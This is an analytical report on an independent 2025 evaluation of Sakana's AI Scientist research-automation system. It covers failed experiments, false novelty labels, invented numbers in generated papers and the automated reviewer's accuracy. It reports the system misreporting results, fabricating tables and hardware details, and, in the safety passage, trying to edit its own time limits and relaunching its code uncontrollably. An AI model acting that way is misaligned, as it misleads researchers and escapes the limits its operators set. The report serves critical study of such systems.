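# The 2025 independent evaluation of Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" by Beel, Kan and Baumgart

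## What the AI Scientist does and what Sakana claimed for it

The AI Scientist is a program that uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to a finished paper. Sakana AI released it in August 2024 with academics at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The company is based in Tokyo, and according to its *Company Info* page, David Ha, Ren Ito and Llion Jones founded it in 2023.

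Six months after the release, Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart, who had no part in building the system, published a hands-on test of it, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). They reported that five of twelve experiments failed, that the system labelled well-known techniques as new, and that several of its papers contained invented numbers. They likened the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but still called the system a significant leap forward in research automation. Beel and Baumgart work at the University of Siegen in Germany, and Kan leads the WING research group at the National University of Singapore. WING's project page, *Assessing the AI Scientist*, traces the test to Beel's sabbatical visit in October 2024 and mentions weaknesses that needed "much handholding".

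How fair that mixed verdict is depends partly on what Sakana had promised, and on what the program does when someone runs it.

### From template to finished paper

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024), the technical paper behind the release, describes three phases (generating ideas, running experiments and writing the paper), followed by an automated review. A person must first supply a template containing working code for a small experiment on the chosen topic, a script that plots the results, and layout files for the paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system most computer scientists use. One of Sakana's templates trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, which takes a few minutes. The user also writes a prompt stating the research goal and one or two seed ideas as examples of the research wanted. Sakana's own seed ideas were very simple, such as changing the learning rate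 (the size of the correction a model makes at each training step).

The system then prompts a language model for a new research idea and shows it the ideas already on the list. It repeats this until it has enough new ideas, which was fifty in Sakana's runs. Each entry has a description, a plan for the experiment, and the model's own scores for the idea's interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The system also prompts the model several more times to reason step by step and criticise its draft. Lu and colleagues borrowed this scheme from evolutionary computation, in which a program creates new candidate solutions by altering old ones, and used the language model to make the alterations.

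The model then checks whether the idea is new by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. It labels the idea as new or not new based on the results, and the system discards ideas too close to existing work. According to Beel and colleagues, each search returns at most ten results, and the model can search up to ten times and sees abstracts and bibliographic details rather than whole papers. They also found that only the new-or-not label affects what happens next, and that the model's self-assigned scores appeared to have no effect.

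The system runs its experiments through Aider, an open-source coding assistant that edits existing code in response to requests in ordinary language, using whichever language model the user has chosen. Aider first plans a list of experiments, then changes the template's code and runs it. If the code crashes or takes too long, the system returns the error message to Aider, which can attempt up to four repairs. After each successful run, Aider receives the results, writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds. Finally, it edits the plotting script and adds a description of each figure to the notes. This first version of the system cannot see images, so everything it later writes about a figure comes from those notes.

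The limits of this phase were fairly clear in advance. Lu and colleagues put the best success rate of Aider, the component that does all the programming, at 18.9% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. They called that remarkable, and it was for mid-2024. But it meant that Aider failed on about four out of five realistic tasks, although the AI Scientist's small, self-contained templates gave it easier work.

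Aider also writes the paper. It fills in the blank layout one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion, under instructions to use only results from the notes. The system leaves the related-work section until last and gives the model up to 20 rounds of Semantic Scholar searches to find papers to cite. After one more pass to cut repetition, the system compiles the LaTeX into a PDF and sends any errors back to Aider.

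The last component, the automated reviewer, extracts the text of the PDF and scores the paper according to the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It also lists strengths and weaknesses and recommends acceptance or rejection. Lu and colleagues reported that its accuracy was close to that of human reviewers.

In the full design, those review scores go back into the archive of ideas and shape the next ones, so the program builds on its own findings much as a scientific community does. In the runs they report, Lu and colleagues left this step out and generated all the ideas first so that many experiments could run in parallel. They saw no drop in average review scores as a result, but no finished paper in these runs influenced a later idea, although their own paper's subtitle refers to "open-ended" discovery.

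### Sakana's case

Computers had contributed to science long before 2024. Earlier systems searched for materials or tuned the settings of machine-learning models within limits that experts had set, and a person then interpreted and wrote up the findings. Other tools used language models to brainstorm, write code or comment on drafts. The AI Scientist combined these tasks in what Lu and colleagues called the first end-to-end pipeline. It produces ordinary papers with code and logs attached, so people can inspect what it did.

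The pipeline was also cheap and fairly general. Lu and colleagues gave a cost of less than $15 per paper and produced hundreds of papers in about a week, largely on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. They covered three subfields of machine learning:

- diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step (here, points forming simple two-dimensional shapes);
- small language models that predict text character by character;
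- "grokking", a poorly understood effect in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

Their main example is the paper "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", which the system produced with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" proposes splitting the network that removes noise into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, and letting the model learn how much weight to give each branch at each step. The system wrote the code, adjusted it after weak early results, and invented a new kind of plot to show how the weights shift over time. On a dataset of points in the shape of a dinosaur, the gap between generated and real data fell by 12.8%. Lu and colleagues checked the main numbers in the paper against the experiment logs and found an exact match. They rated the system's performance as about that of an early-stage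 researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works.

Sakana announced "the beginning of a new era in scientific discovery" in machine learning. It said the system can produce papers that exceed the acceptance threshold of a top conference, as judged by Sakana's own automated reviewer.

### What the runs produced

Lu and colleagues ran four language models on each of the three templates. Their figures add up to the following totals, and the idea counts include the seed ideas.

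| Language model | Ideas | Labelled novel | Successful experiments | Finished papers | Highest review score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | 6 | $750 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | 5 | $900 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | 5 | $30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | 3 | $360 |

Of the 616 ideas, 290 (47%) led to papers. The rate varied with the subject. Sonnet turned 38 of 51 diffusion ideas into papers but only 20 of 52 in language modelling. GPT-4o lost another 24 projects after the experiments had worked, mostly because it struggled to write valid LaTeX. DeepSeek Coder finished the most papers and cost almost nothing, but many of its papers lacked sections or results.

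On these totals, the price claim is accurate for three of the four models. Sonnet's papers cost about $9 each. GPT-4o's cost about $20 each, above the advertised figure, and Beel and colleagues later chose GPT-4o for their test.

More than four fifths of the ideas passed the novelty check, and GPT-4o labelled all 51 of its grokking ideas as new. Each model judged its own ideas, so Lu and colleagues warned against comparing the models on this measure. They also noted that language models tend to overrate how novel their ideas are. The tables therefore don't show how many of the 515 ideas labelled novel an expert would have accepted as new.

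The claim that the AI Scientist "can produce" papers of conference standard is accurate only for a few papers at the top of the range, which, on the reported scores, met the threshold rather than exceeding it. Lu and colleagues set that threshold at 6, about the average score that human reviewers give to papers NeurIPS accepts. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and template, Sonnet on diffusion, had a paper that reached 6, and its average was 3.82. The typical paper fell well short, since the highest average for any combination was 4.05. The ten papers that Lu and colleagues selected for discussion scored between 3 and 5, and the one they showcased received a 5 with a recommendation to reject.

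### The flaws Sakana listed itself

Lu and colleagues openly acknowledged defects in the paper they showcased. The branch for local detail was supposed to process an enlarged version of the input, but the code used only its first two dimensions, so the enlargement had no real effect. The method did improve the results, though perhaps for a different reason than the paper gives. The paper named the wrong graphics processors, since the system had no way to identify the right ones, and cited only nine references. It also reported a worse result as a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)" on a measure where lower is better. The automated reviewer only partly caught the most serious problem, by asking for more detail about the enlargement step.

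Their general list of limitations is longer, and some of it is more damaging:

- Different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas.
- Aider failed to implement a significant fraction of the ideas, and sometimes implemented one wrongly in a way that was hard to notice.
- With few experiments per idea, comparisons were often unfair, for instance because the new method simply used a larger network.
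- Some language-modelling ideas looked impressive because the code leaked information about the text the model was supposed to predict.
- The system sometimes misjudged which of two numbers was larger, or changed the measure of success and then compared the result with a baseline on the old measure.
- In early versions it occasionally invented an entire table of results. An explicit instruction to report only observed results resolved that particular fault, but invented details such as hardware remained frequent.

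The system also had safety problems. One run produced code that kept relaunching itself until someone intervened, and another filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments overran their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the limit instead of speeding up the code. Lu and colleagues recommended running it only in a strictly isolated environment. They also advised treating its papers as hints of ideas worth following up rather than taking them at face value.

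Sakana's own list therefore includes many of the kinds of problems that Beel and colleagues later found. But it describes how often they occur only with words like "occasionally" and "sometimes", so a user cannot tell whether one paper in fifty has a serious error or one in two.

### The paper and the publicity

Beel and colleagues write that they initially assumed the system needed only a prompt to start work, and that requiring a template "significantly limits" its autonomy. Sakana had disclosed this requirement. Lu and colleagues mention the "simple initial codebase" in their introduction and explain the template at the start of their description of the system. The company's announcement, *The AI Scientist*, also describes the starting code. SiliconANGLE (2024) pointed out as early as 13 August that the need for existing code called into question the system's ability to innovate.

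But a reader who stopped early would have missed it. The abstract of the technical paper speaks of "fully automatic scientific discovery" and does not mention a template, and neither do the summary points at the top of the announcement. The announcement also suggests that an open-source codebase from GitHub could serve as the starting point. Beel and colleagues found that the code has to follow a special format, so users must first adapt whatever they have. (A mode that needs no template came with later work, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*.)

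The announcement also covered the system's flaws less fully than the technical paper. In the announcement, Sakana AI mentioned "occasional flaws" and listed three limitations, including wrong implementations and errors in evaluating results. The invented tables and the advice not to take the generated papers at face value appear only in the technical paper, which many people never read. According to Beel and colleagues, the most enthusiastic reviewers, some with hundreds of thousands of followers on YouTube and X, had relied on Sakana's information without trying the system.

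Beel and colleagues attribute to Sakana the statement that the system can run the whole research cycle "without any human intervention except for initial preparation", but this should not count as the company's own claim. The phrase is not in Sakana's announcement, and the reference given for it leads to sakanaai.org, whereas the company's website is sakana.ai. It is unclear who runs the cited site. The criticism does not depend on this quotation, since "fully automatic" and "perform research independently" are Sakana's own words.

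## How the test was run, and how the system's ideas and experiments fared

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) posted the first version of their evaluation, *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, on the preprint server arXiv on 20 February 2025. In the subtitle, they asked whether the system was wishful thinking or a step towards "Artificial General Research Intelligence", their term for an AI that falls short of general intelligence but can do research indistinguishable from a human's. In later versions, they changed the title slightly and shortened the term to Artificial Research Intelligence (ARI). They published the final version as *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist: Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?* (2025) in volume 59, number 1 of SIGIR Forum, a publication for researchers in information retrieval, the study of search and recommendation.

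The issue is dated June 2025, but on 25 August the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), Beel's team at Siegen, still described the paper as forthcoming. SIGIR Forum (2025) lists the paper under "Opinion Papers" rather than "Papers". The label fits, because the test takes up about six of the first version's sixteen pages and most of the rest recommends how researchers, universities and publishers should respond to such systems. The main results stayed the same across versions, except that the abstract later gained a wrong figure about code changes.

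### One student, one algorithm, one dataset

Baumgart ran the system. He was then a third-year bachelor's student in computer science with strong Python skills and basic knowledge of machine learning. According to WING, he worked remotely as a research assistant during Beel's stay in Singapore. Beel and colleagues expect a typical user to have more expertise, so they treat their usability findings as a lower bound. They published their code, with a file that recreates the software environment, so others can repeat the runs.

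Beel, Kan and Baumgart ran the AI Scientist with the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o and gave no reason for the choice. In Sakana's own runs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written the best papers and GPT-4o the second best. The test therefore shows how the AI Scientist performed with a good model for the time, but not the strongest one available to it.

The topic was "green" recommender systems. A recommender system predicts what a person will like from past behaviour, and the green variety tries to do so with less energy. Baumgart wrote a template around three standard ingredients:

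- FunkSVD, a simple algorithm that describes every user and every film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. It learns the numbers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which means correcting them slightly after each example.
- MovieLens-100k, a much-used dataset of about 100,000 film ratings. The template used 80% of them for training and split the rest equally between tuning and testing.
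- Root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of how far the predicted ratings are from the real ones. Lower is better.

The task prompt ended with "Your goal is to find novel ways to optimize energy-efficiency." Beel and colleagues mention only one metric when describing the template, RMSE, which measures accuracy, so the system apparently had to find its own stand-in for energy use, such as training time.

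The evaluators supplied two seed ideas: adapting the learning rate during training so that the model reaches a good solution sooner, and e-fold cross-validation, a method Beel's group had recently developed for testing a model with less computation. The AI Scientist then generated ten ideas of its own, whereas Sakana had requested fifty in each of its runs. The ten included pruning the model's lists of numbers, storing numbers at lower precision (quantisation), stopping training early, and processing the ratings in small groups (micro-batching).

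Beel and colleagues list as limitations their use of a single dataset, a single research field, fixed seed ideas and a template they had written themselves. In the first version of the paper, they also mention manual changes to suit their hardware. They do not list their reliance on one language model, which matters at least as much, since results differed widely among the four models in Sakana's tables. A test of twelve ideas from one template can reveal kinds of failure, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common they are.

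### Twelve ideas, all labelled new

The novelty check, which can show the model at most a hundred abstracts per idea, labelled all twelve ideas as new.

At least four of the system's ideas were not novel. Micro-batching is a known technique, for which Beel and colleagues cite work from 2018. Hybrid matrix factorisation, which combines models of the FunkSVD type with other methods, is also established, and they say it has no direct connection with saving energy. The other two were seed ideas that Beel and colleagues had given the system.

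The labels on the seed ideas are the best evidence about the system's novelty check, because the evaluators knew the right answer in advance. They had included adaptive learning rates as an illustration and noted that the idea was not novel, but the system labelled it novel. The labels are not evidence about the system's creativity, because people wrote the seed ideas.

The e-fold case is less clear-cut. Baumgart, Wegmeth and colleagues (2024) had called the method novel in *e-Fold Cross-Validation for Recommender-System Evaluation*, and Beel and colleagues gave it 7 out of 10 for novelty in the seed file. The idea was only months old, but it was already public, and Beel and colleagues report that papers using exactly that name were available on Semantic Scholar. GPT-4o could hardly have learned of the method in training, since it was first proposed in June 2024, a month after that version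 of the model, but the search was meant to fill such gaps.

Beel and colleagues blame the errors on keyword matching without deeper synthesis of the research. That is plausible, but they do not print the model's searches, so it is hard to tell whether it failed to find the relevant papers or found them and misjudged them. Sakana's instructions probably contributed. Sakana tells the model to be "a harsh critic", but also to call an idea novel if it has searched sufficiently and found no paper that overlaps significantly. A poor search therefore makes the model more likely to call an idea novel. Sakana also tells the model that a search works best when it can recall a paper's exact title or authors, which is little help with papers it has never encountered.

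Under the "significant overlap" standard, a familiar technique can also easily count as new if it is applied in a new setting. There may well be no earlier paper on micro-batching to save energy in this kind of recommender system, even though any specialist would recognise the method. Beel and colleagues accept that some of the ideas may be new within their field, but object that many simply apply existing techniques to matrix factorisation and would add little.

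The novelty check passed all twelve ideas, but it does not pass every idea it is given. In earlier trial runs, the system labelled some ideas as not novel. GPT-4o also passed 136 of 154 ideas in Sakana's runs, and at that rate all the ideas in a batch of twelve would pass more than one time in five. The evidence shows that the check misses well-known work, but not how often.

Beel and colleagues write in the published abstract that the system wrongly classified "several" generated ideas as novel, and the summary on their website has "many". Their examples support a weaker claim, because they name only two such ideas among the ten that the system generated. No outside expert assessed the other eight.

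### Five experiments that never ran

Five of the twelve ideas produced no working experiment. Aider, the coding assistant, often cycled through flawed versions of the same code until it ran out of attempts. All five failures were among the ten ideas the system had proposed itself, and it completed the experiments for both seed ideas.

The 42% failure rate comes from a small sample, and its 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for such proportions, runs from about 19% to 68%. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the ideas were independent, when they all came from one model working on one template.

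The failure rate was consistent with Sakana's own published results. GPT-4o had completed experiments for 69 of the 136 ideas it labelled novel, a failure rate of 49%. The rate varied by template, from 32% on language modelling to 59% on diffusion. The evaluation used a new template in a different field, and its result fell within that range. This is useful confirmation, but it adds little to the case that Sakana had misdescribed the system.

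Micro-batching and hybrid matrix factorisation, the two generated ideas that Beel, Kan and Baumgart single out as wrongly labelled as novel, were both among the five failures. The novelty check had let them through, and it was luck that coding errors kept them from becoming papers. The seed ideas did become finished manuscripts.

### The e-fold experiment

Code that runs can still test the wrong thing. Beel and colleagues' most detailed example is the e-fold experiment.

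Cross-validation measures how well a model predicts data it has not seen. In the usual k-fold form, a researcher splits the data into k equal parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one and tests it on the one left out. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then averages the scores. The average is more reliable than a score from a single split, but it takes k times the computing and energy, as *From Theory to Practice* (Mahlich, Vente and Beel, 2024) points out.

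The e-fold method saves energy by stopping once the scores have settled. In Baumgart and colleagues' version, the program calculates a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) around the average score after each fold and stops when the interval's width barely changes. They simulated this on five algorithms and six datasets and compared it with the full ten folds. On average, the method stopped after 4.15 folds, which they count as 41.5% of the energy, and its scores differed from the ten-fold scores by 1.81%.

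The AI Scientist planned to test e-fold cross-validation with e set to 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout, so the comparison never took place. The plan also missed part of the method. Testing four fixed values is close to ordinary cross-validation with few folds, whereas in the seed idea, the program chooses the value intelligently or adjusts it as it runs.

The system then compared its result with a baseline it had not re-run, and e-fold cross-validation appeared to perform better. Beel and colleagues count the missing baseline run as a failure of the AI Scientist. It would be fairer to call it a design flaw, because Sakana's standard prompt includes the baseline results and an instruction that Aider does not need to run them again. For most ideas this is a sensible way to save work, because the old result remains a valid comparison if the new method changes only the model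 and the data and scoring stay the same.

This idea changed the scoring method. The template used one fixed split of the data, so the stored figure was probably not a cross-validation result. A fair test needed a new k-fold run on the same data. Sakana's list of limitations includes a similar mix-up of old and new measures.

Beel and colleagues call the reported gain in accuracy impossible. Cross-validation assesses a model but does not improve it, so the e-fold method cannot make FunkSVD better at predicting ratings by using fewer folds. At most, it can reach about the same score with less energy.

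A lower error figure can occur by chance or because the two figures come from different test data. In their first version, Beel and colleagues named statistical noise or a faulty baseline as possible causes. They later cut that sentence, which is a pity, because it made clear that cross-validation can't really improve a model, even if the error figure falls. A competent researcher who saw such an "improvement" would have looked for the bug, but the AI Scientist wrote up the result.

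The testers were unusually well placed to notice this, since Baumgart and Beel had developed the method. Beel and colleagues write in the published abstract that the completed experiments "often" gave flawed or misleading results, but they do not say how many of the seven had errors in their design or code. They refer readers to their code repository for further examples. The e-fold case shows that the system can complete an experiment, get a meaningless result and fail to notice, but not whether this is the usual outcome.

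### How much the code changed

Beel and colleagues also measured how much Aider changed their template, which had 6,260 characters of code. The following table gives the net change in characters in each of the five rounds of experiments for the seven ideas that ran, with totals in the last two columns.

| Idea | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total | Share of template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
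| e-fold cross-validation (seed) | 818 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 818 | 13.1% |
| Adaptive learning rate (seed) | 95 | 766 | 407 | 28 | 1 | 1,297 | 20.7% |
| Dynamic factor adjustment | 538 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 538 | 8.6% |
| Green metrics | 168 | 97 | 162 | 176 | −18 | 585 | 9.3% |
| Quantised SGD | 1,173 | −36 | 17 | 258 | 169 | 1,581 | 25.3% |
| Time-aware early stopping | 392 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 396 | 6.3% |
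| Sparse-aware SGD | 524 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 525 | 8.4% |

The published abstract by Beel and colleagues wrongly states that each iteration added 8% more characters on average; only the first did. The five iterations added an average of 529, 118, 83, 66 and 21 characters, or about 2.6% of the template per iteration and 13% in all. If each had added 8%, the code would have grown by nearly half. The main text has the correct figures, and the abstract of the first version does not contain the claim. The error weakens the paper's own argument, because the actual changes were smaller than the published abstract claims.

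Beel, Kan and Baumgart take the small changes as a sign of limited adaptability. The table includes zeros, and four of the seven ideas had a net change of four characters or fewer after the first round. But a net count is a poor measure of how much the ideas changed, because it subtracts deletions from additions, so a line replaced by another of equal length counts as no change.

The e-fold experiment shows the problem. The AI Scientist planned to change a 2 to a 3, then to a 4, then to a 5, but it ran the same setting repeatedly. The count would have been zero each time even if it had followed its plan perfectly, so the zeros in the table don't show whether it did.

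Sakana's design also encourages small edits. The prompt gives Aider the example of testing one value of a setting per run, and it forbids extra command-line options, so Aider has to edit the file even to change one setting. Under those rules, one large edit followed by several tiny ones is a reasonable way to run an experiment. There is also no human comparison, and a researcher adding early stopping to a script of this size might not write many more than 396 characters.

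The wider criticism that the system reworks its template instead of devising new methods may still be right. The ten ideas are better evidence for this than the character counts, since nearly all of the ideas adjust matrix factorisation or how it is trained. A student replication, *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025), also found very small edits, often below 1%, but it too counted characters. Judging adaptability would require reading the successive versions of the code to check whether each run tested what the plan called for and whether the system changed course when a result made no sense, neither of which happened in the e-fold experiment.

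## The papers, the automated reviews and the cost

The AI Scientist wrote a manuscript for each of the seven experiments that ran. GPT-4o had done worse in Sakana's own runs, failing at the writing stage on 24 of 69 projects. The manuscripts were six to eight pages long, and six of them had tables or charts. At a glance they looked like ordinary conference papers, but Beel and colleagues found problems when they read them closely.

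### Old references and wrong numbers

The median manuscript cited five works, and only five of the 34 references across all seven manuscripts were from 2020 or later. The related-work sections were poor throughout and often cited irrelevant papers. The manuscript on e-fold cross-validation cited none of the existing papers on that method. Several manuscripts cited a general textbook on deep learning, which Beel and colleagues take as a sign of a weak literature search.

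Some of the old, general references may have come from Sakana's layout files, which already contain citations. Sakana instructs users to replace these with more relevant ones, in instructions that Socket's *ai4s* page reproduces, but Beel, Kan and Baumgart used the files unchanged. But the system also had 20 rounds of searching to find better references, and it missed papers with "e-fold cross-validation" in the title.

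Four of the seven manuscripts had structural faults, such as missing or repeated figures, duplicated text, or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four also had wrong or invented numbers, including settings and performance results that did not match the experiments. Beel and colleagues don't say whether these were the same four, so between four and seven manuscripts had at least one of these problems.

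The share of papers with wrong numbers is probably the most useful result of the test, because Sakana had described the frequency of such errors only with words like "occasionally". Four of the seven papers had them, but the sample is small, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 25% to 84%. Even at the low end, one paper in four would contain false numbers, which is too many for anyone to use the results unchecked. The evaluators don't give separate totals for minor errors, such as a misreported learning rate, and serious ones, such as an invented accuracy score that can reverse a paper's conclusion.

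### A saving of one second

One manuscript presented a new algorithm as energy-efficient. The evidence was a lower prediction error and a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use rose.

Runtime fell by 0.9%, and energy use would fall by the same proportion if the computer drew constant power. But two runs of the same program can easily differ by a second, so only repeated runs could show whether the saving was real. None of the manuscripts reported confidence intervals or significance tests. The extra memory use also makes constant power doubtful. A 0.9% rise in average power would cancel the saving, so the figures don't show whether the algorithm used less energy or more.

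The lower prediction error is not evidence of energy efficiency. Beel and colleagues add that one would expect an algorithm tuned for energy to predict worse. This is a little too strong, because stopping training early, for example, can both save time and improve predictions, since a model that trains for too long starts to fit the noise in its data. The manuscript needed an explanation of this kind but did not include one.

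The evaluators overstate this case as well. Their abstract describes what seems to be the same experiment as "consuming more computational resources", but the experiment used more memory, not more time.

### The unmotivated undergraduate

Beel and colleagues expected reputable conferences and journals to reject these manuscripts. They thought an undergraduate might still pass a course with one if the instructor did not check the code or the experiments. So they compared the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline, "formally structured but careless in execution".

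The evaluators present the comparison as their opinion. No instructor graded the manuscripts, and nobody tried to distinguish them from real student papers. The evaluators also didn't test the abstract's claim that many reviewers and instructors might fail to distinguish the output from human work if they assessed it only superficially. The claim is plausible, since the manuscripts have all the usual parts and read fluently, but some have a placeholder for a conclusion, which would quickly reveal that they were machine-generated. As a proper test, the evaluators propose a competition at a major conference in which reviewers judge AI-generated and human papers without knowing which is which.

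Sakana had rated its system higher, at the level of an early-stage machine-learning researcher. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Lu and colleagues were describing one selected paper by Claude Sonnet 3.5, their best model, and the evaluators everything GPT-4o produced from one template.

### What the automated reviewer noticed

The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. In Sakana's results, the 45 papers that GPT-4o finished also fell short of the acceptance threshold of 6, with none scoring above 5.

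The automated reviewer's reasons were weaker than its verdicts. It often flagged the use of a single small dataset, which was accurate, but the evaluators had supplied only one. It also flagged weak theoretical justification and possible biases. It overlooked redundant text, missing sections and flawed results, and according to Beel and colleagues it missed all the truly serious problems they had found.

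The automated reviewer could not have caught some of those problems, because it reads only the text of the PDF. It cannot detect that the e-fold code never changed its setting, or that a number in the paper differs from the one in the logs. A human reviewer without the code would miss these too. But a missing conclusion and a one-second saving presented as a success are both visible in the text.

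The reviews were well organised and plausible enough that an editor might not recognise them as machine-written. Beel and colleagues rated them below strong human reviews but above the brief, careless ones that conferences sometimes receive, and suggested using the tool for feedback on drafts. They also warned that the people who weigh reviews at a conference will have to judge them on more than tidy formatting.

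### Nine rejections out of ten

The evaluators also gave the automated reviewer ten human-written papers from OpenReview, a site where conferences publish submissions and reviews. Human reviewers had accepted five and rejected five, while the automated reviewer rejected nine.

The published details of this result contradict each other. Beel and colleagues write that the nine papers the system rejected included four that humans had accepted, and that the one paper it accepted was one that humans had rejected. But if the second statement is true, the system rejected all five papers that humans had accepted, not four. The first version of their paper has the same contradiction.

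If the system rejected all five accepted papers, it agreed with the human decision on four of the ten papers, which is worse than tossing a coin. If it rejected only four of them, its single acceptance was correct and it agreed on six.

Sakana had called its reviewer "near-human" based on a much larger test, with 500 submissions to ICLR 2022, another leading machine-learning conference. In that test, the false negative rate is the share of human-accepted papers that the reviewer rejected, and the false positive rate is the share of human-rejected papers that it accepted. Balanced accuracy is the average of the reviewer's accuracy on the two groups, so random guessing would score 50%.

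Lu and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 65% for the best version of their reviewer, against 66% for humans. That version ignores the model's recommendation and accepts any paper with an overall score of at least 6. The table compares the two settings and adds the reviewer from Sakana's 2026 paper. The last column uses each pair of error rates to predict the number of rejections among ten papers, five of which humans accepted. This number is five times the false negative rate plus five times the share of papers rejected by humans that the reviewer also rejects.

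| Reviewer | False negative rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Predicted rejections in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o, own recommendation | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, score of 6 or more | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, own recommendation | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| 2026 reviewer (o4-mini), papers from 2025 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 3.3 |

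Both GPT-4o rows are for the "one-shot" version, whose prompt contains one example review. The evaluators do not say which setting they used, but they describe the output as an accept-or-reject recommendation and mention no threshold. The sample code in Sakana's instructions, as Socket reproduces it, also returns the model's own decision.

The result also indicates that the evaluators almost certainly used the reviewer without the threshold. If the ten papers resembled Sakana's sample, GPT-4o's own recommendations would produce nine or more rejections in about 58% of such tests, compared with fewer than 2% with the threshold. The result is therefore about what one would expect from Sakana's figures. It confirms that GPT-4o's own recommendations are too strict, but it does not refute the 65%, which applies to the reviewer with the threshold. The same error rates also suggest where the mistake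 in the published counts lies, because they make the reviewer more than seven times as likely to reject four of the accepted papers as five.

Beel and colleagues describe a "strong conservative bias" in the automated reviewer. Sakana's figures show that this bias comes from the model rather than the reviewer's design, because Claude Sonnet 3.5 erred the other way, accepting 95% of the papers that humans had rejected.

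### How much "near-human" means

The human benchmark is low. It comes from an experiment in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A program can match this level of agreement and still review papers poorly.

Sakana's test also had weaknesses, which Lu and colleagues disclose. The papers were old enough that GPT-4o might have seen them in training. Lu and colleagues had only the final versions of accepted papers, which had usually been revised after review, but used the original submissions for rejected papers, so the automated reviewer may have been rewarding polish. They also report that the automated reviewer's scores correlated better with the average human score (0.18) than two human reviewers' scores did with each other (0.14). Both correlations are weak, and the comparison favours the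 program because an average over several people is less noisy than one person's score.

A more basic limitation is that Sakana validated the reviewer on human-written papers, then used it to grade machine-written ones. Few ICLR submissions have invented results or a placeholder for a conclusion, so agreement with ICLR decisions is weak evidence that the reviewer can detect such faults. The reviewer failed a small but direct test of that ability on the seven manuscripts.

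For *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Sakana's team replaced GPT-4o with the later o4-mini, which writes five reviews and then combines them into a verdict. They tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for humans, and Sakana AI concluded that it was as reliable as human reviewers. But it now errs towards accepting too many papers instead of too few. It rejects only 17% of the papers that humans accepted, and accepts 52% of those they rejected, three times the human rate. Balanced accuracy hides this change because it weights both kinds of error equally. For a system that mostly produces weak papers, wrongly accepting them is the more serious mistake.

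Other reviewers are harsher. *ScientistOne* (2026), a paper on a rival research system, used an automated reviewer that also searches the literature to grade 15 papers from the successor system, AI Scientist-v2. It reports that the reviewer accepted none. Across all the systems compared, papers scored highest on clarity and lowest on soundness, much as Beel, Kan and Baumgart had found in their own reading.

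Automated reviewing has improved a great deal since GPT-4o. The evaluators had argued that experts should judge the reviews themselves, because humans disagree so much that matching their decisions is a doubtful goal. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study of this kind, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on correctness, significance and evidence combined, above the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The shallow reviews of 2024 therefore reflected the limits of that model and set-up rather than of automated reviewing in general. The study also found far more overlap between AI reviewers (21.0%) than between human ones (3.1%), so a panel of AI reviewers adds less than its size suggests. Lu and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that combining five GPT-4o reviews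 made the verdicts steadier but not noticeably more accurate.

### Six dollars and three and a half hours

The main experiments cost $42 in OpenAI fees, or $6 for each of the seven manuscripts. This includes the failed experiments and the reviews but not electricity or hardware. Beel and colleagues accepted Sakana's figure of about $15 as realistic for more complex work, so they gave a range of $6 to $15.

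GPT-4o's papers cost about $20 each in Sakana's runs. Papers in the independent evaluation cost less, partly because each idea cost $3.50 instead of about $5.80, probably because the task was simpler. The bigger reason is that 58% of the ideas became manuscripts, compared with 29% in Sakana's runs. *AI Scientist in Practice*, the student replication, reports a cost of about €9 per paper.

Human time is the larger expense. Beel, Kan and Baumgart spent 5 hours installing the system, 15 writing the template, and about 10 thinking up seed ideas, checking outputs and refining results. Excluding installation, the work took 25 hours, or roughly 3.5 hours per manuscript. Including it raises the average to 4.3 hours.

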